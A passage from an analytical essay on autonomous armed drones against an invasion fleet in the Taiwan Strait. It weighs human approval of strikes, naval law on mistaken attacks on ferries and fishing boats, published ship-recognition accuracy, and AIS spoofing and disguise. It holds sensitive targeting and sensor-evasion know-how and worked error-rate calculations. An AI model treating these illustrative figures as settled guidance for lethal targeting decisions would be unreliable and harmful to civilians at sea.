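Douer and Meyer's own calculations use graded evidence instead of a yes-or-no video. They measure discrimination as the gap between the average readings from targets and from harmless objects, relative to the random variation in each. The operator's share falls below 20% when the software discriminates more than twice as well as the operator, and is close to zero when it discriminates more than three times as well. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

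The share rises again if the operator and the designer value the outcomes differently. With software three times as good as the operator, it goes from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when either the operator or the designer demands more than ten times as much evidence as the other. A commander who cares much more about ferries than the designer did would therefore have good reason to keep an approver. Having engineers change the software's setting might be simpler, if the commander knows what it is.

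These results assume a rational operator who knows exactly how good the software is. Approval would be less useful if fog or a disguise fooled both the operator and the software, or if the operator showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### When the drone cannot ask

Because an uncrewed weapon can take risks that a crew could not, Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an armed submersible might have to surface, switch on its sonar or wait for a supervisor's permission before attacking. Taken to its limit, this argument would rule out fully autonomous attacks. They also raise the objections that it may not be reasonable to demand precautions that would probably get the weapon destroyed, and that other people's lives may depend on its mission. The second objection is serious for Taiwan, where soldiers on the beach would face the landing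 ships that the drones failed to stop.

A compromise in which the weapon refers only low-confidence identifications to a person would not protect a ferry that a drone misidentifies with high confidence. Referral also requires a working communications link, and a submersible that transmits may reveal its position.

A person can sometimes still choose the target despite jamming, because some drones can hold a lock after losing the link to their pilot. In tests that Ukraine ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A landing ship is much bigger, so a drone could perhaps lock on from farther away. Russia also uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. These methods are most promising near the beach and would be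 hardest to use 40 to 80 kilometres out, where Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones to attack any ship they find.

Even an unreliable link may be worth using. Suppose only one request in three reaches the operator in the example above, and a drone that gets no answer does not attack. In the strait, the drones would attack about 11 enemy ships and 0.6 civilian ships. With the same values as before, the net gain is worth about five enemy ships, slightly more than the drones could achieve alone at their best setting for the strait. But about 29 of the 40 enemy ships would get through. In the box, the drones alone achieve a net gain worth 34 enemy ships, and requiring approval over this link would lose about two-thirds of it.

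On these numbers, the commander should require approval in the wider strait but not in the box. The commander must also state in the order what the drone does when nobody answers. Douer and Meyer find that an operator who must approve each attack may have the same influence as one who can only veto it, but their model leaves out time. When the link is down, a drone that attacks unless vetoed will attack a ship that a drone needing approval would spare.

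## Whether the law tolerates a known rate of mistaken attacks

A commander who has seen the drones' test results knows before launch that a search of the whole strait will probably lead to attacks on about 19 civilian ships. The law of armed conflict sets no numerical limit on mistaken attacks. It imposes several duties on anyone who plans an attack, and lawyers disagree about which duty covers a mistake the planner could predict.

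### The duties and whom they bind

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists these duties most fully. The nearest equivalent for war at sea is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994).

| Duty | Protocol I | San Remo Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives (distinction) | Articles 48 and 52 | Paragraphs 39 to 41 |
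| Use no weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective | Article 51(4) | Paragraph 42(b) |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Paragraph 46(a) and (b) |
| Presume civilian status or use in case of doubt | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Paragraph 58 |
| Choose methods that minimise incidental harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Paragraph 46(c) |
| Do not attack if the expected incidental harm is excessive (proportionality) | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Paragraph 46(d) |
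| Call off the attack if that harm becomes excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | Paragraph 46(d) |

A ship is a military objective if its "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A landing ship qualifies by its nature, while a ferry qualifies only through its current or planned use.

The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but China, Russia and Ukraine have. The United States does accept many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Taiwan, which most countries do not recognise as a state, is not a party. China might argue that a war over Taiwan is an internal matter, to which the rules for wars between states do not apply. *The Use of Roll-On / Roll-Off (RORO) Ferries in Military Operations* (2023), by lawyers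 at the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, considers this argument and suggests that opponents could rebut it, though the paper does not necessarily reflect official American policy.

Even for its parties, the Protocol has limited force at sea. Under Article 49(3), Articles 48 to 67 apply to naval warfare only when it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, so most of them do not cover a drone attacking a ship in the middle of the strait. Article 57(4) separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians at sea. For the rest, a commander has to rely on customary law and the San Remo Manual, which is not a treaty. Legal and naval experts wrote it in a personal capacity between 1988 and 1994. Most of its provisions restate existing law and a few go further, according to an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

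### Why proportionality does not settle the trade

The attack threshold used earlier puts attacks on civilian ships and attacks on enemy ships on the same scale. Proportionality is a different calculation, despite the resemblance, because it weighs only incidental harm. If a fishing boat is alongside a landing ship, the commander must ask whether sinking the landing ship is worth the likely deaths on the boat. If a drone mistakes a ferry for a landing ship and attacks it, the harm to the ferry isn't incidental, because the ferry is the target. The strike brings no military advantage, so no harm from it could be proportionate. The mistake is a failure of distinction, and the legal question is whether the commander did enough to prevent it.

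A supporter of the drones could reply that the "attack" is the launch of the whole force, since under paragraph 46(d) of the San Remo Manual, harm is weighed against the advantage expected from "the attack as a whole". The commander could then set the sinking of 36 enemy ships against the loss of 19 civilian ones. But Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol forbids bombarding separate military objectives as if they were one when they lie in a town or a similar concentration of civilians. Although its drafters were thinking of cities, the same reasoning applies fairly well to a strait with 24 civilian ships for each enemy ship. It hardly applies to a box with 40 enemy ships and 10 civilian ones.

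"Excessive" also has no agreed number. Neither the Protocol nor the Manual gives a rate of exchange between civilian lives and landing ships.

The duty to minimise harm is often more decisive. If the whole fleet is inside the box, searching the whole strait adds about 19 attacks on civilian ships and none on enemy ships. Ordering the wider search would probably be unlawful even if the loss of 19 civilian ships were not excessive. If only half the fleet is inside, the comparison is less clear, because the narrower order gives up 18 attacks on enemy ships. Kraska (2025) notes in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* that commanders need not adopt an alternative plan if it would probably bring less military advantage.

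### Whether a foreseen mistake can be reasonable

Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted of needlessly devastating northern Norway. The rule protects an officer who takes care but honestly mistakes a ferry for an enemy ship and fires. When the drones attack the ferry, however, the commander has not made that mistake. The commander believed only that the drones would misidentify about 2% of civilian ships as enemies, and this belief was correct.

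Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that using such a weapon can still be lawful. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are inside the building. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood supposes the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, so the bomb would be proportionate. He thinks the drone must then be lawful too, and that the duty to minimise harm would require the commander to use it instead of the bomb.

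One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone singles them out. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and so cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. Only the commander attacks, and the commander has directed the attack at the headquarters. On this view, the drone's errors, like the blast of a bomb, are foreseeable side effects that the commander must minimise and weigh against the military advantage.

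This example is persuasive largely because all the civilians are inside a lawful target. A ferry five kilometres from the nearest landing ship is not inside one, and a missile aimed accurately at the landing ship would not hit the ferry. The argument applies to the strait only if the whole search area is treated as the objective. Wood also assumes that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, which is doubtful if China lands troops from ferries.

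The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the U.S. Military Academy, published Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* in 2025. Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. At first the risk seems unacceptable to him, given the modest gain of destroying one vehicle. But the law requires reasonable judgements in good faith, not certainty, so he looks for ways to make the drone usable. The commander could fly it at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from the schools where they park.

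Under these limits, the drone meets far fewer buses, and none carrying children. Like the box, the limits reduce the expected harm without improving the drone's recognition. A commander in the strait could likewise launch the drones between ferry sailings. By the end of the example, Trumbull's operator is confident that the drone will not strike civilian objects, but Trumbull does not explain how confident the operator must be. Even in the box, the drones have about an 18% chance of misidentifying at least one of the ten civilian ships.

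Commanders can foresee human mistakes too. If a navy's crews misidentify 3% of the civilian ships they meet, an admiral who sends out enough patrols can expect some mistaken attacks, and nobody concludes that patrols are illegal. But each crew must still look at each ship and hold its fire when in doubt. The drones apply a preset threshold, and whoever set it decided in advance how much doubt to tolerate.

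Neither the Protocol nor the Manual sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When drones searching the whole strait class a ship as an enemy, there is a 35% chance that it is civilian, which most people would call doubt. In the box the chance is under 1%. Trumbull reads Articles 50 and 52 as prohibiting attacks when the status of a person or object is in doubt. Article 52(3), however, covers things "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" that someone may be using for military ones. It clearly applies to a ferry that may have troops aboard, but less clearly to a radar contact that may be either a ferry or a landing ship. For such a contact, the main legal constraint is the duty to verify the target.

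A commander who knows the error rate must give an order that is reasonable given that rate, and cannot later claim to be surprised by the errors. Knowing the rate does not by itself make the order unlawful.

### Better sensors and stricter duties

What counts as reasonable can change as weapons improve. *Clarity and Consequence* (Davit Khachatryan, Lieber Institute, 2025) discusses uncrewed aircraft, such as Anduril's Fury, that fly ahead of crewed fighters. They draw enemy fire and extend what the pilot can see, which gives the pilot more time to check a target. Because the law judges pilots on the information reasonably available to them, better information raises the standard they must meet, and a mistake that confusion would once have excused may count as a failure of diligence.

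Khachatryan writes about pilots who still make the decision, but his argument also applies to the strait. A false-attack rate of 2% might be defensible while no better software exists, but it would be much harder to defend if the navy had an update that cut the rate to 0.4% and had not installed it.

This could tempt a navy not to measure the error rate, but ignorance is a poor defence because Trumbull's version of the standard includes what commanders reasonably should have known. A navy that launched forty drones without finding out how often they mistake ferries for landing ships would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

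The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet. Khachatryan points out that an operator can cancel an attack only if they can reliably override the machine, which is impossible when a drone is out of contact. The commander can prepare for changes only in advance, by setting a short time limit and conditions for stopping.

### Looser rules at sea

Kraska, who teaches at the U.S. Naval War College, argues that the law protects civilians less strictly at sea than on land. People at sea live and fight aboard ships, and civilians are less likely to be near the fighting. He identifies three differences.

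The list of lawful targets is longer than under the Protocol's definition, because it can include ships and cargo that sustain the enemy's war effort without directly supporting military action. Both sides attacked such shipping in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and Kraska says that Russia and Ukraine have done so in the Black Sea. He thinks the San Remo Manual was wrong to adopt the Protocol's narrower definition. With the longer list, fewer of the drones' attacks on merchant ships would count as mistakes, even if the drones were no better at recognising ships.

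The law requires "reasonable" precautions at sea rather than "feasible" ones. Kraska's examples are warning a ship by radio, diverting it, boarding it, and postponing an attack when civilian boats appear. Of these, a drone out of contact can only postpone the attack, and only if it recognises the boats. Its commander can still issue warnings before launch. The difference between the two standards may be small. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls the sea standard "a little less far-reaching", and the United States has treated the two as equivalent.

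The third difference concerns proportionality. Kraska argues that attackers need to count civilians near a targeted ship but not those aboard it. One of his examples is the Wilhelm Gustloff, a German transport that a Soviet submarine sank in January 1945. About 1,000 of the nearly 10,000 people aboard were naval personnel, and many of the others were children. Some 9,000 people died. Kraska considers the ship a lawful target because it carried naval personnel and anti-aircraft guns.

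His case is weakest for passenger ships. By his own account, the experts who drafted the San Remo Manual meant its ban on excessive harm to cover attacks on passenger vessels. The lawyers at USINDOPACOM also concede that the status of a ferry's civilian crew may matter to proportionality. So the law may well require a commander to weigh the harm to 500 civilian passengers before attacking a ferry that is also carrying 50 soldiers.

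None of these differences permits anyone to attack a neutral ferry by mistake. A footnote by Kraska also counts against a commander who knows the error rate. In 1973, Israeli forces fighting Syrian missile boats sank two merchant ships at anchor off Latakia. Kraska says the Israelis had to consider proportionality because the merchant ships were close to the missile boats, unless they sank them inadvertently, since they would not then have expected the damage. The commander of the drones does expect damage to about 19 civilian ships, without knowing which ones.

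### When a civilian-type ship becomes a target

According to the explanation of the San Remo Manual edited by Doswald-Beck (1995), enemy merchant ships are normally exempt from attack, although a navy may capture them under certain conditions. They can become military objectives through their conduct, such as laying or sweeping mines, cutting undersea cables, attacking other merchant ships, carrying troops or resupplying warships.

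A ferry carrying troops to the beach is therefore a lawful target. China has openly practised using ferries this way. The 15,000-ton ferry Bang Chui Dao took part in a landing exercise in 2019, and observers counted 30 commercial vehicle ferries in large exercises in 2022. USINDOPACOM criticises China for doing nothing to make these ships look different from ordinary ferries. If a drone hits a civilian ferry by mistake, much of the moral blame may therefore fall on China, but the ferry is still not a lawful target. The same ship may carry commuters one week and marines the next with almost no change in its radar profile.

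The status of a militia boat depends on what it is doing on a given day, and belonging to the militia is only weak evidence of that. Haddick, in *Which ships will be combatants in the Taiwan Strait?*, treats fishing boats as combatants if they carry heavy weapons or mines, scout for the fleet and report what they see, or crowd around the fleet to confuse enemy sensors. China has equipped as many as 20,000 fishing boats and other small civilian vessels for this kind of scouting. The San Remo Manual partly supports Haddick, since small coastal fishing boats lose their exemption if they intentionally hamper the movement of combatants. But a militia member who is out fishing, or a crew caught among the warships by accident, is not intentionally hampering them.

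Coast guard cutters normally enforce the law, but Haddick thinks they become targets when they join military operations. One of China's displaces 12,000 tons and is larger than an American guided-missile cruiser. During an invasion, a cutter escorting landing ships would clearly be a target. In a blockade, it might instead stop and search a neutral grain ship. The Manual says a merchant ship becomes a military objective if it searches neutral merchant ships on the enemy's behalf, so it would be strange to protect a cutter doing the same. This reasoning assumes that an armed conflict has begun, which the two governments may dispute.

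An empty merchant ship is the hardest of these cases. If it has just landed tanks and is going back for more, its purpose makes it a target even though it is empty. If it is an ordinary Chinese cargo ship going home, Taiwan could capture it but, under the Manual, could not attack it. The broader American view might allow an attack if the ship's trade sustains the war. An empty neutral ship trying to leave the strait is protected on either view.

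Merchant ships can also lose their protection by persistently refusing to stop when a warship orders them to. The drones cannot give that order or wait for a reply, so this rule could not justify their attacks.

### What a closed zone changes

Ships inside a declared exclusion zone keep their legal protection. Under paragraphs 105 and 106 of the San Remo Manual, the same law applies inside and outside the zone. The state declaring the zone must announce it publicly, limit its size and duration to what military necessity requires, and provide safe passage for neutral ships if the zone would seriously obstruct access to neutral ports.

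The Nuremberg trial of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, is the main precedent. Germany had declared large operational zones and ordered its submarines to sink neutral merchant ships in them without warning. The tribunal held that this violated the 1936 London rules on submarine warfare, which forbid sinking a merchant ship before its crew is safe unless the ship resists or refuses to stop. It did not increase Dönitz's sentence for these breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had also ordered their submarines to sink ships on sight in some waters. The judgement clearly states the rule, but it also shows that the rule did little to restrain these navies.

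A zone can still make an attack easier to justify. Haddick recommends warning civilian ships away from a war in the strait, and Kraska counts using maritime zones to divert them as a reasonable precaution. A commander can take into account that most civilian ships have left, but a trawler stranded there by a broken engine does not become a military objective. An order to attack every ship near Taiwan, as in the hellscape plan, would need evidence that the ships there at the time were part of the invasion.

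### Naval mines and the convention of 1907

Navies have long used contact mines, which explode when any ship hits them. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, drifting mines kept sinking fishing and trading boats. China's delegates told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of their countrymen.

The conference regulated mines instead of banning them. The one-hour limit on drifting mines comes from Hague Convention VIII, which also requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose. The convention forbids laying mines off enemy coasts and ports with the sole aim of intercepting commercial shipping. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop monitoring a minefield, they must announce the danger area as soon as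 military needs allow.

The convention supports the claim that the law does not require every weapon at sea to recognise its target. States accepted some risk to merchant ships and controlled it through the position of the mines, public notice and time limits. An order confining the drones to an announced box for an hour follows the same approach, and would be safer than a minefield left there for months.

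The convention offers much less support for a search of the whole strait. Ships can sail around a minefield once a navy has announced it, whereas a drone looks for ships and flies to them. The convention also never allowed navies to treat merchant ships in general as lawful targets, though its ban on laying mines against commerce is weak because a state can nearly always claim another purpose. It covers only contact mines, and it applies only if every state in the war has joined it. The San Remo Manual extends its approach to newer mines. Under paragraph 83, a navy must give notice when it arms mines unless they can detonate only against military objectives, so mines that can reliably tell ships apart need less public warning.

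### Taiwan's rules of engagement

Taiwan's rules are stricter in some respects than Kraska's account of naval law. In July 2024, its military published a pocket card for soldiers, which Tsai, McLaughlin and Nasu translate in *Taiwan's New Rules of Engagement* (Lieber Institute, 2024). The card requires soldiers to take "all feasible precautions". Before attacking, they must have "clearly identified" the target as a legitimate military objective and, if circumstances permit, warned civilians.

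The card does not mention autonomous weapons. A drone that matched a contact to a particular class of landing ship could arguably satisfy the identification rule. A drone that locked on to any ship could satisfy the rule only if the commander had good reason to think every ship in its path was part of the invasion.

Taiwan's defence minister has also redefined the "first shot" that allows its forces to act in self-defence to include a "first move", such as Chinese military ships or aircraft entering Taiwan's waters or airspace. Commanders could then respond even if an attack had cut their communications with the government. But a first move might come while the usual ferries and merchant ships were still in the strait. Tsai and colleagues warn soldiers not to confuse the right to self-defence with permission to ignore the rules on targets, which apply as soon as the fighting starts.

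They also find errors in the card. Read literally, its sentence on proportionality refers to damage from "an attack against civilians". Such an attack would be unlawful however little damage it did. The card leaves the rules for particular missions to commanders, who would have to decide how close a match the drones need before attacking.

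## How well weapons can tell warships from civilian ships when the enemy disguises them

A drone's target profile works only if enemy ships match it and civilian ships do not. An enemy who knows roughly what the drones look for can undermine both conditions. Putting troops on an ordinary ferry lowers the drones' hit rate, h, because the ferry does not look like a landing ship. A false warship signal from a fishing boat can raise the false-attack rate, f. If the commander loosens the profile to catch disguised ships, f rises further because civilian ferries also match it. The 2% in the earlier examples therefore depends partly on what the enemy does.

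### What each source of information adds

Civilian ships use many of the same sensors to avoid collisions. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of radar, cameras and AIS. The table also covers sound, radio emissions and movement.

| Information | What it can show | Ordinary failures | How an enemy can interfere |
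|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position, speed and rough size, day or night | Waves, heavy rain, ships close together | Jamming, decoys |
| Infrared image | Outline and heat, even in darkness | Heavy rain, hot background | Changing the heat pattern |
| Visible image | Hull shape, deck equipment, markings | Fog, darkness, glare | Changing the ship's appearance |
| Sound | Engine and propeller noise | Other ships, changing water conditions | Masking or imitation |
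| Radio emissions | Kind of radar or radio aboard | A silent ship gives no information | Silence or imitation |
| AIS | Name, type, position, course | Many small boats lack it | Silence or false data |
| Movement | Speed, course, likely destination | Ships with different purposes move alike | Copying normal traffic |

Radar works at long range and at night, but an ordinary ship's radar shows little of another ship's shape. Even the sharper X-band type can separate two ships at the same distance only if their directions differ by at least half a degree to one degree. At 10 kilometres, one degree is about 175 metres, so a fishing boat beside a landing ship can disappear into the landing ship's echo. A drone's radar has a smaller antenna, which normally makes it even harder to separate ships.

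Cameras show more of a ship's shape. *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026) pairs infrared and visible images of the same scenes at sea. In fog, the visible images lose contrast and ships' edges blur, while the infrared images usually keep more of the outline. Strong reflections can also overexpose part of a visible image and hide details of the hull. Infrared works in the dark too, because it picks up the ship's own heat.

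A typical infrared camera in Liu and colleagues' comparison records 640 by 512 pixels. If its view is 20 degrees wide, a 100-metre ship seen from the side at 5 kilometres spans about 37 pixels. That is enough to detect a ship but perhaps not enough to tell a landing ship from a ferry. The image becomes more detailed as the drone carrying the camera approaches, but at 200 kilometres an hour the drone reaches the ship in 90 seconds.

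Radio emissions from an air-defence radar are strong evidence that a ship is a warship, unless someone is imitating them, because fishing boats don't need such a radar. A warship's crew can switch the radar off, so the absence of emissions is only weak evidence that a ship is civilian.

Two sensors make a good check on each other if the same disguise is unlikely to fool both. Changing a boat's appearance may fool a camera, but it does not change the boat's speed on radar. More sensors don't help much against a real ferry with troops aboard, however, because they will all correctly identify it as a ferry.

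### Published results for undisguised ships

Armed forces keep most of their results secret. The public evidence comes mainly from researchers who train software on satellite images, underwater recordings and photographs.

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The images came from two public collections, FUSARShip, which shows details as small as about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, which is limited to about 20 metres. The table gives the best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the three types. Guessing would score 33%.

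| Training images | Test images | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | FUSARShip | 73% |
| OpenSARShip | OpenSARShip | 53% |
| FUSARShip | OpenSARShip | 46% |
| OpenSARShip | FUSARShip | 33% |

The drop in the last two rows is an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. In the last row, the model labelled 64.5% of the ships correctly, but it would have scored the same by calling every ship a cargo ship, because 64.5% of the FUSARShip images show cargo ships. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels.

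Awais and colleagues also removed one type of ship from the training images and checked whether the software was less certain when tested on that type. A drone would need this ability to spare ships it did not recognise. They measured how often an unfamiliar ship got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88%, for tankers in FUSARShip. For cargo ships and tankers in OpenSARShip, the best was only 58%. Each figure comes from the combination of model and score that performed best in that case, so typical results were lower.

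*A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that three of the 16 ship classes in the OpenSARShip radar image dataset account for 95% of the images. None of the three is a warship. Researchers often use only the three to five largest classes, according to the survey, so rarer types are often left out altogether.

Results for underwater sound depend heavily on how researchers divide the recordings between training and test data. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) first used ShipsEar, a collection of five-second clips in five classes. Their software scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines how many ships of each type the software finds with how often it is right when it names that type. But nobody can check whether clips from the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data. If they did,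 the software may have recognised the recording instead of the type of ship.

The researchers then used DeepShip, which contains cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs, and kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test data. The best score was 0.72. The change of collection may explain part of the difference. But DeepShip has 609 recordings of only 265 ships, so some ships may still appear in both the training and the test data. When Soti and colleagues tried to reproduce another group's published accuracy of 95% on DeepShip, they got 62%. They could not fully explain the gap, partly because the original publication left out some details.

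Other software tries to recognise individual ships by their sound. In *ONCship* (2026), which draws on about 4,500 hours of recordings, the first guess was right just over 53% of the time, and the right ship was among the first five guesses almost 70% of the time. This could help a navy follow a known ship, but a weapon that relied on the first guess would often attack the wrong ship.

*Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the problem a commander faces. Its dataset contains overhead images of 5,214 ships in 106 classes, mostly naval. The best software scored 82.5 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how well it finds ships and identifies their exact class. On amphibious ships, the group that includes landing ships, it scored 68.5. More than 70 of the classes have fewer than 40 examples each, so the software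 had little training data for them.

These scores cannot be converted into h and f, because mistaking one class of Chinese destroyer for another lowers the score but does not matter to a commander who wants to sink both. The images also show ships from above, while a drone flying low would see them from the side.

Nobody assembled these collections to test deliberate disguise, though some of the research covers other difficult conditions. Radar satellites can see through cloud and rain, and Awais and colleagues tested unfamiliar types of ship. In the earlier example, the drones needed an f of 0.42% or less to search the whole strait, and none of these results shows that they could achieve it. A military system might do much better than the published scores suggest, because telling a fishing boat from a landing ship is easier than telling a cargo ship from a tanker. But it might do much worse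 against an enemy who had studied how it works.

### A ship's type, cargo and purpose

Even software that never mistakes a ship's type can attack the wrong ship. Suppose 20 of the 40 enemy ships are ferries carrying troops, and 20 ordinary ferries are also in the strait. The drones recognise 90% of ferries as ferries but cannot tell which ones carry troops. The commander could order the drones to spare all ferries, attack them anywhere, or attack them only in a box off the landing beach. The box contains all 20 troop ferries and one ordinary ferry.

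| Order | Troop ferries attacked | Ordinary ferries attacked | Correct-attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare all ferries | 0 | 0 | – |
| Attack ferries in the whole strait | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Attack ferries only in the box | 18 | 0.9 | 95% |

Better recognition would not improve these shares. Even with perfect recognition software, the drones searching the strait would attack all 20 troop ferries and all 20 ordinary ones. The box works because a ferry that approaches an open beach alongside landing ships is probably carrying troops, whatever it looks like. A ferry's location becomes much weaker evidence if China captures a port and unloads its troops where ordinary ferries dock.

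Missiles are even easier to hide than troops. At a 2022 airshow in Zhuhai, China displayed a missile launcher that fits into standard shipping containers. According to Kraska and Logan's *Get Ready for the New Rules of War in the Indo-Pacific* (2025), it needs a crew of four, carries up to four missiles and reportedly gives off no electronic signals. They caution that China may never deploy it on merchant ships. If it does, a container ship carrying the launcher could look exactly like one carrying ordinary cargo.

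The ship's papers may not help either. Kraska and Logan imagine a ship with a Panamanian flag, a Chinese owner, a Korean master and a crew from India, the Philippines and Ukraine. The crew might not know about the missiles. If one container ship in 200 carried a launcher, drones ordered to attack all container ships would attack 199 harmless ones for each launcher. Kraska and Logan recommend searching suspicious ships or persuading neutral ports to hold them, and they want software to look for oddities in shipping records and ship movements. These methods could narrow down which ships to examine more closely before anyone launches a drone.

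### False identities around Taiwan

In late August 2025, an AIS signal calling itself "Russian Warship 532" began to appear and disappear in the Taiwan Strait, the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea. It seemed to travel faster than any ship could. On 17 September it matched the movements of a Chinese fishing boat north of Taiwan and then vanished. O'Neil and Shats (2026) infer in *Silent Shadows*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, that the fishing boat was transmitting the signal. Several other fishing boats appeared to send the same signal elsewhere.

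A drone that relied on AIS might mistake the fishing boat for a warship and attack it. The crew could belong to China's maritime militia, but the tracking data do not show who ordered the false signal or why. O'Neil and Shats suggest that China may want to test Taiwan's response, overstretch its coast guard or hide other ships among false contacts.

Ships can also use AIS to look more harmless than they are. In 2023, a Philippine coast guard spokesman reported that a Chinese coast guard ship following a Philippine ship had changed its AIS identity to that of a fishing vessel. Between May and August 2025, two tankers sailed up and down the Taiwan Strait, apparently without entering port, and repeatedly switched their AIS off and on. They used other identities when sailing away from Taiwan, probably to hide that they were going to Chinese ports.

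A foreign flag or a missing AIS signal is poor evidence of hostile intent. About 73% of the world's cargo vessels fly a foreign flag, often to save money, and small fishing boats rarely have AIS at all. Taiwan uses the term "three no's" for boats without a name, home port or ship's certificate, which are hard to identify even up close. In March 2025 it detained one that was carrying about 500,000 litres of fuel, probably for other Chinese vessels. But O'Neil and Shats think many of the Chinese boats in the strait really are fishing, though sometimes illegally.

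AIS silence is weak evidence that a fishing boat is working for the enemy. Suppose that 10 of the 500 fishing boats in an area are working for the invasion fleet, and that attacking a civilian boat is nine times as bad as attacking an enemy one is good. An attack is then worthwhile only if the evidence is at least 441 times as likely to come from an enemy boat as from a civilian one. If 80% of the enemy boats and 40% of the others have their AIS off, silence is only twice as likely to come from an enemy boat. In practice the threshold should be even higher, because sinking a militia boat is worth much less than sinking a landing ship.

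Disguise hides the enemy and also endangers real fishermen. Each militia boat that passes for a fishing boat gives the defender another reason to distrust fishing boats. A commander who responds by attacking boats with no AIS signal will hit poor fishermen without transmitters, crews whose transmitters have failed and captains who have switched theirs off for fear of attack.

### Comparing a boat's movement with its appearance

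Changing how a boat looks is usually easier than changing how fast it must travel to arrive in time. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, uses this to look for drone boats disguised as civilian craft. A camera on shore identifies the type of boat while radar tracks it. Software then flags the boat if it is moving unusually fast for its type or closing unusually fast on the defended site.

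Yemen's Houthi forces have already used this kind of disguise in the Red Sea, using fishing boats as camouflage and placing dummies aboard drone boats. Reifschneider also tested printed patterns meant to confuse the camera's recognition software. The patterns hid the boat from the software in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 attempts they never made it label a hostile boat as civilian. A radar track with no matching boat on camera would still alert the defenders, so physical disguise is the more serious problem. These results come from only a few dozen images.

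To learn how ordinary vessels move, Reifschneider used AIS records from the U.S. coast for one week in June 2023, which included 95,849 tracks from 13,174 such vessels. He set the limits so each check would flag about 5% of ordinary approaches.

No tracks of drone-boat attacks are publicly available, so Reifschneider took real approaches by civilian vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. The table shows how often each check flagged boats that posed as pleasure craft and turned straight towards the target from within four nautical miles (about 7.4 kilometres).

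| Speed during the attack | Flagged for speed | Flagged for closing on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 30 knots | 96% | 99% |

The closing check is much better than the speed check at 15 and 20 knots because many pleasure boats travel at those speeds but few head straight for a berth or an anchored ship. Most of the flags at 10 knots, and most of the speed check's flags at 15 and 20, were false alarms triggered by the civilian vessel's own movements before the simulated attack began.

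A boat that approaches slowly or indirectly may avoid both checks, but it takes longer to arrive. If it stays below the closing-speed limit for pleasure craft, it needs at least half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles. The checks may flag a boat that turns towards the target at the last moment, but the defenders could have a minute or less to respond.

At least one of the two checks raised a false alarm in 4.9% of encounters in ordinary traffic that Reifschneider had not used to set the limits. The rate was 12.3% for pleasure craft, the most plausible disguise for a fast drone boat, so a busy marina could produce many false alarms.

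There are other reasons for caution. AIS records are tidier than real radar tracks and leave out boats that do not report their position. The simulated boats change speed instantly and follow simple paths. The main results also rest on few independent cases, because the 121 simulated attacks were built from only 56 real trips. Reifschneider calls for trials with real radar, cameras and boats before anyone relies on the method.

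The software only flags boats, and Reifschneider presents it as a way to decide which ones need attention first, not as an autonomous means of stopping them. Someone who receives a false alarm can look again or radio the boat. If a weapon attacked every ship the software flagged, then at a false-alarm rate of 4.9% it would attack about 47 of the 960 civilian ships in the strait, compared with 19 for the drones in the earlier example.

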